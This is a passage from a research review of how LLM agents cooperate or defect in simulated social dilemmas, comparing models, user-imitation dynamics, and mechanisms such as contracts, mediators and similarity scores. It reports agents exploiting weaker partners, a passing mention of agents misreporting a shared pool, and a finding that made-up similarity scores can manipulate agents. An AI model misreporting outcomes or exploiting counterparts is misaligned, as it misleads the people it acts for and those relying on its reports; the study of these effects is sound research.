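| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 14 / 16 | 15 / 17 / 37 | 36 / 41 / 50 | 41 / 61 / 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 24 / 28 / 29 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 20 / 40 / 36 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
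| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 31 / 36 / 32 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| Expected by chance | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without errors, aggressive strategies again did worse than chance in every case. With the direct prompt, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted an aggressive majority much better than the older ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies hardly ever cooperated and earned 1.08 against its cooperative strategies, about half what ChatGPT-4o's earned. Errors removed most of this resistance. With errors and an aggressive majority, nearly all the results were close to the two-thirds expected by chance, and only the Gemini models exceeded it.

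Asking a model to revise its strategy raised the payoff of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all four newer models. Both studies warn that this could help aggression spread. But revised strategies labelled aggressive can be only slightly aggressive. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's played each other, each earned 2.43, compared with 3 for full cooperation, while two of GPT-5.4 Mini's under the direct prompt earned 1.02 each. If aggressive strategies took over, payoffs would therefore be about a fifth below the full-cooperation level in a Claude population and about two-thirds below it in a GPT population.

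Zúñiga Bolívar finds that the provider was the best predictor of the outcome but warns against treating it as the cause. Google's two models differed clearly from each other. Each provider's own model also turned its strategies into programs, whereas ChatGPT-4o had done this for both models in 2025, so coding mistakes could look like a difference in behaviour. All 500 runs draw on the same 75 strategies for a given model and prompt, so a new set of strategies might give different results.

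As independent support, Zúñiga Bolívar cites tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, who also found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. In those tournaments the models chose every move themselves. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, all the models were fairly small and some were already old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

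### Hundreds of users in small and large groups

Retaliation is easy in two-player matches because it harms only the player that defected. In their simulation of 512 users, Willis and colleagues used games played in groups of 4 or 64, where an agent sees how many others cooperated but not which ones. The users could also switch between models. The current version of the paper tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

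The other two dilemmas, besides the public goods game, were a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. In the collective-risk game, contributing costs 1, and everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, a cooperator takes half its share of the stock and a defector takes its full share. The stock grows back completely if everybody cooperates and is gone after one round if everybody defects.

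The next table gives the average share of users with each model and attitude after 2,000 generations. Efficiency is the group's earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Type | Public goods, 4 | Risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
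| Claude, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| All collective | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Efficiency | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Large groups did badly in all three games. They scored 4% in the public goods game and 23% in the risk game, but a group in the risk game would score about 24% if nobody ever contributed.

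Willis and colleagues think group selection probably sustained cooperation in the small groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective agents, and if the agents in those groups earn enough, users copy them even though collective agents earn less than the others in mixed groups. This fits the example of conditional cooperators, who must make up a much larger share of the population to succeed when groups are large.

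But group size also changed the incentives. The pot doubles regardless of group size, so for each unit it puts in, a contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, an agent that defects for twenty rounds while the others always cooperate earns about 46 in a group of four, compared with 40 if it had cooperated. In a group of 64, it earns about 79. Its defection depletes the small group's stock, which reduces its own later catches, but barely affects the large group's stock.

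An experimenter could separate the two explanations in the public goods game by raising the multiplier along with the group size. With a multiplier of 32, a contributor in a group of 64 would again get back half a unit.

### A selfish instruction doesn't always produce a selfish agent

No model was the most successful in every setting. GPT agents with selfish instructions dominated two of the games in large groups, while Gemini agents made up 84% of the population in the common-pool game with groups of four. About half of these Gemini agents had selfish instructions, but the groups still reached 91% efficiency. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, selfish Gemini agents grew to 87% of the population and efficiency rose slightly, to 94%.

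Gemini's selfish strategies were far more likely than the others to open with cooperation. The most typical selfish GPT strategy for the public goods game cooperates only after at least half of the other players have cooperated for two rounds in a row. In a group of its own copies, no copy cooperates first, so none ever contributes, and the group earns the same as one made up of agents that always defect.

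In the public goods game with groups of four, stronger selection led to worse outcomes. The share of users with collective instructions was 53% when the selection strength β was 0.25, 40% when it was 1 and 18% when it was 4, and efficiency fell from 71% to 49%. The number of games agents played in each generation made almost no difference.

### Whether newer models did worse

The February 2026 version of the paper claimed that newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) tended to produce worse results than older ones (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B) when users put their own gain first. The current version drops the three older models and no longer makes the claim.

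The original comparison was weak evidence. Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies whether the prompt asked for exploitative or collective ones. A model that ignores an instruction to exploit others will look robust when every user gives that instruction, but that is little evidence of how well it cooperates. Willis and colleagues also had to leave out many of Llama's and Mistral's strategies because the models couldn't turn them into working programs. This probably favoured simple strategies.

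Some of the bad results from newer models had little to do with selfishness. In the collective-risk game, GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies relied on a rota, with even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out any such arrangement. When the other players didn't follow the rota, these strategies punished them by defecting.

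Zúñiga Bolívar's results suggest the opposite for the direct prompt without errors. Aggressive strategies took over less often with the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models than with the older ones. But with errors, they took over more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same prompt. The two studies use different games, group sizes and selection rules, so they don't show whether newer models generally do better or worse.

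### Generations of donors

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve copies of one model play a donor game. In each round, one agent in every pair gives up some of its units and the other receives double that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, but a donor sees how much the recipient gave last time and how generous the recipient's partner in that exchange had been. The six agents with the most units survive, and six new ones write their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This goes on for ten generations.

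Over five runs per model, average earnings rose across generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell for GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude strategy started by giving 40%, and one from the tenth generation started by giving 62%. In the printed examples for GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

Small differences in how much the first generation gave seem to have affected whether cooperation grew. Claude's agents failed to build up cooperation in two of the five runs. In those two, the first generation gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. These figures suggest a threshold, but with only five runs it is a guess.

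Selection may not have caused most of the change. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to rewrite strategies in one direction, behaviour will drift that way even if the survivors are no different from the agents that dropped out. An experimenter could test this by picking survivors at random and giving their advice to new agents.

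When donors could also pay to take units away from a recipient, Claude's agents earned more and Gemini's much less. Gemini's agents used the option in 14% of encounters. Claude's used it in 0.06%, or about four times across all five runs, so actual punishment can't explain their gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the runs may have turned out better by chance.

### What the simulations leave out

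In the two studies by Willis and colleagues and in Zúñiga Bolívar's, a strategy can respond to earlier moves, but its author can't revise it during play. An agent that calls its model every round could notice that all the agents are waiting for one another to start, and go first itself or, if allowed to talk, propose a plan. It could also discover new ways to exploit the others.

Anonymity makes cooperation harder in the group games. An agent that sees only the number of defectors can't single them out, so it can retaliate only by hurting the whole group. In the donor game, where agents could treat partners differently, cooperation depended on how much they knew about those partners. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last gift, without the longer chain of gifts before it, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer grew among Gemini agents.

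The imitation rule also assumes that users know what other people's agents earned and care about nothing else. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with weaker agents showed little sign of noticing that they were getting worse deals, so they had little reason to copy the stronger ones. If most users are like that, successful behaviour, cooperative or selfish, will spread much more slowly than in these simulations.

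## Rules and agreements that sustain cooperation between unequal agents

In the simulations where users copied one another, free-riding spread easily in large groups because an agent could retaliate only by hurting everyone. Better rules can make cooperating the best choice even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. If the agents differ in ability, though, a rule may fail because the weaker agent can't use it properly, or it may help the stronger agent far more than the weaker one.

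### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In Press and Dyson's example of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore yields 2 more than cooperating.

When the game repeats and the partner retaliates, taking that gain lowers a player's payoffs in later rounds. Against a Grim player, cooperating yields a higher expected total payoff in this game as long as the chance of another round is above 50%.

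Reputation works in a similar way when partners change. A defector's next partner has not been harmed, but it can check the defector's record and refuse to cooperate. However, a plain list of moves doesn't show whether a player defected to cheat or to punish a cheat. Under a rule called "standing", a player loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply this rule, players also need to know about their partner's earlier partners.

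A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for any player who delegates to it, and it announces in advance what it will do. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a lone delegator. A player's own payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
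| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

Under a contract, players agree to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose a lone defector has to pay the cooperator an amount t. The defector then keeps 5 − t, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if t is more than 2. With a payment of 3, the game becomes:

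| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so nobody has to pay. A payment of 1.5 would be too small. A lone defector would keep 3.5, and the cooperator would get 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. One player could then keep defecting, make the payment each time and still end up with more than the other. The sharing bonus that nearly tripled o3's output in Yadav and colleagues' task resembles a contract payment, except that the experimenters paid it.

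Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among self-interested players. The two that depend on further rounds can do so when those rounds are likely enough. But none guarantees cooperation, since players can refuse to sign a contract or ignore a mediator, and everyone defecting remains an equilibrium.

### How well the mechanisms worked

CoopEval compares the four mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Each player has a reason to name one less than the other, which leads both to name 2, although both would get more if they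 both named 5.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every combination of these models three times, except in the reputation condition. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points.

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Qwen and the non-reasoning Gemini also defected almost every time, so defection is no longer limited to reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on reasoning text. The prompt may also contribute, because defecting is the right choice for an agent told to maximise its own points. Li and Shirado, who found much more cooperation from non-reasoning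 models, gave them no goal.

In the repetition and reputation games, agents saw the last three rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, all agents voted, and the winning design was the only one available. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

The next table shows the average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

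| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 83% | 84% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 81% | 78% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 67% | 71% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 47% | 88% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 70% | 80% |

Contracts did best on average, but their lead comes mostly from the public goods game. That game has three players, so an agent that retaliates against one free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract charges only the free-rider. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts. Most models had trouble writing contracts for that game, and only 50% to 67% of their proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 94% of all proposals in the public goods game.

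### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

When agents got a new partner every round, the average fell from 59% to 32%. It fell further, to 23%, when the record also covered the earlier partners' histories, even though players need that information to tell a punisher from a cheat.

The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners whose records showed a defection in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so agents had little reason to build a good record.

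Also, in the prisoner's dilemma with the basic record, the agents' average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. One would expect the opposite, because a good reputation is worth more when further rounds are more likely.

Tewolde and colleagues offer two explanations, which they didn't test. Agents may think free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing. A few defectors may also spoil cooperation for everyone, because each agent has to judge other agents' disputes correctly.

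Contracts and mediators avoid these problems because they settle everything within one encounter, so an agent doesn't need to know what its partner did before. This makes them better suited to mixed groups in which agents often meet strangers running on unknown models. But the experiment's software always knew who had defected and always collected the payment. Outside an experiment, somebody has to check what each agent did, and a contract would be of little use if a powerful agent could misreport what happened, as the kings in SovSim misreported the pool.

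### How the weaker models fared

The next table shows, on the same scale, individual models' earnings averaged over the four games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B are the weaker models here.

| Mechanism | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 11% | 14% | 9% | −13% |
| Repetition | 65% | 62% | 59% | 54% | 50% |
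| Reputation | 20% | 38% | 33% | 40% | 34% |
| Mediation | 85% | 86% | 76% | 58% | 24% |
| Contract | 114% | 56% | 83% | 78% | 45% |

All five models earned more under each mechanism than with none, but some gained much more than others. GPT-4o finished 15 percentage points behind Gemini under repetition, 61 behind under mediation and 69 behind under contracts. GPT-4o earned about as much under repetition as under contracts, although the group did much better under contracts.

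Gemini's 114% means it earned more than it would have under full cooperation, which is possible only at other agents' expense. Contracts can cause this when they transfer more points than necessary. One contract in the prompts that Tewolde and colleagues print gives an agent 18 points for one action and takes away 3 for the other. In a two-player game, a lone defector would transfer 21 points to the other player, although just over 1 would remove the temptation to defect in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. An agent that always cooperates is safe under this contract, but one that occasionally defects by mistake could lose far more than it would in the original game.

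GPT-4o often made that kind of mistake. It sometimes worked out which action was best and then still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its low payoffs therefore reflect this habit as well as a lack of understanding, and CoopEval can't separate their effects.

The weaker model didn't always earn less, either. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the most, averaging 1.78 points. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected. Claude's result varied so much between repetitions that one bad set of contracts could explain its low average, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

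### What each mechanism demands of an agent

An agent offered a contract has to work out how it would change the game's payoffs. One sample contract in the printed prompts takes 6 points from an agent for choosing the action that means cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and gives it 11 for choosing the one that means defecting. Signing it would make defection even more tempting.

The best evidence that weaker models struggle with contracts comes from a stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a cooperating partner and full cooperation earns 5 points. Repeating the game raised GPT-4o's average score from 3.25 to 4.38 and Qwen's from 3.56 to 4.94. With contracts, both models averaged 3.53. Tewolde and colleagues say this may mean that contracts are too complicated for less capable models.

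An agent judging a mediator has to check what the mediator does when only one player delegates. One mediator in the printed prompts plays the same action whether one or both players delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma that action is cooperation, so anyone who delegates to it can be exploited by a player who doesn't. Even a good mediator is dangerous for an agent that only partly understands it, because if that agent cooperates on its own instead of delegating, the mediator defects against it on the other player's behalf. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which may be why they did so much worse than the other models under mediation.

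Repetition and reputation seem to demand a good memory, which CoopEval didn't test because its prompt listed the recent rounds. The weaker models' trouble in the repeated public goods game and traveller's dilemma began in the first round, when there were no earlier rounds to remember. GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in that round, and so did GPT-5.2. An agent that has to keep its own notes over many encounters might do worse, though this is a guess.

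A weaker agent doesn't have to design an agreement if it can recognise a good one. Tewolde and colleagues found that one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, particularly with contracts, so a stronger agent can write the terms. The stronger agent could also write terms that favour itself, but it had little opportunity to do so in CoopEval because payments depended on a player's action and not on who the player was. The prices that Opus got from Haiku in Project Deal suggest that a stronger agent might also get better contract terms, but CoopEval provides no evidence either way.

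Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to models that earn more. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7% to 2% of the way to the full-cooperation payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or more. This is encouraging for populations in which users can switch, but part of the rise came from GPT-4o and Qwen becoming rarer, so it doesn't show that the weaker models learned to use the mechanisms.

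### Telling agents how similar they are

An agent might also cooperate because it expects its partner to think as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents in a single prisoner's dilemma how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. The payoffs were the same as in CoopEval, where each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

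Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 50%. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Causal decision theorists reject it because the agent's choice doesn't affect what the partner does, and they recommend defecting even against an exact copy.

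The nine models differed sharply, as the next table shows. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model at each score.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |

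At a similarity score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that identical reasoners would both see that defection is the dominant choice and defect. The six models in the last row also reasoned from this similarity but concluded that both would cooperate.

The six models behaved roughly as the calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from scores of 10% to 30%. But the effect depended on the game and the wording of the prompt. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%.

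Agents also trusted meaningless scores. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told the agents that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude responded to it anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds of the time.

This makes similarity scores risky when agents differ. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini were both told they were 90% similar, Gemini would probably cooperate and get nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini would defect and get 3. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use made-up scores to manipulate agents.

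They also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. The models averaged 1.71 to 1.73 points when the scores came from moral or personality questions, but 1.02, almost complete defection, when the scores came from very hard academic questions, on which the models often disagreed. Agents of unequal ability would probably disagree on such questions even more, so scores based on them could discourage cooperation between the agents that most need help cooperating.

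Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores based on the moral or personality questions second among the mechanisms, just above mediation. The ranking compares their prisoner's dilemma results with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition averaged 1.77 points and mediation 1.83, so these scores would rank below both. Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models.

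### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents often have to win a stranger's cooperation by talking, without a contract, mediator or similarity score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this. Twenty-five teams wrote agents without knowing which situations or partners their agents would face. The agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between two villages, and play social dilemmas as contestants on a reality show.

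The contest tested each agent in two kinds of group. In one, copies of the agent were the majority ("residents") and met a few outsiders, which tested whether the copies could keep cooperation going. In the other, the agent was in the minority (a "visitor") and had to fit in with how the others already behaved.

The agents averaged 0.43 out of a possible 1. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used as a baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that the organisers had labelled before the contest as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

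Persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the baseline, while the worst agents were particularly poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. A contract could partly make up for weakness in either skill, since it penalises defectors whether or not anyone persuades them to cooperate. However, the contest didn't test contracts, and an agent would still have to persuade the others to sign one.

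All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could change only the software around it. The differences in score therefore come from agent design, and the contest can't show how a stronger model would treat a weaker one. The model is small and old, and it sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice situations, so Smith and colleagues suspect that some teams tailored their agents too closely to those situations for them to cope with new ones.
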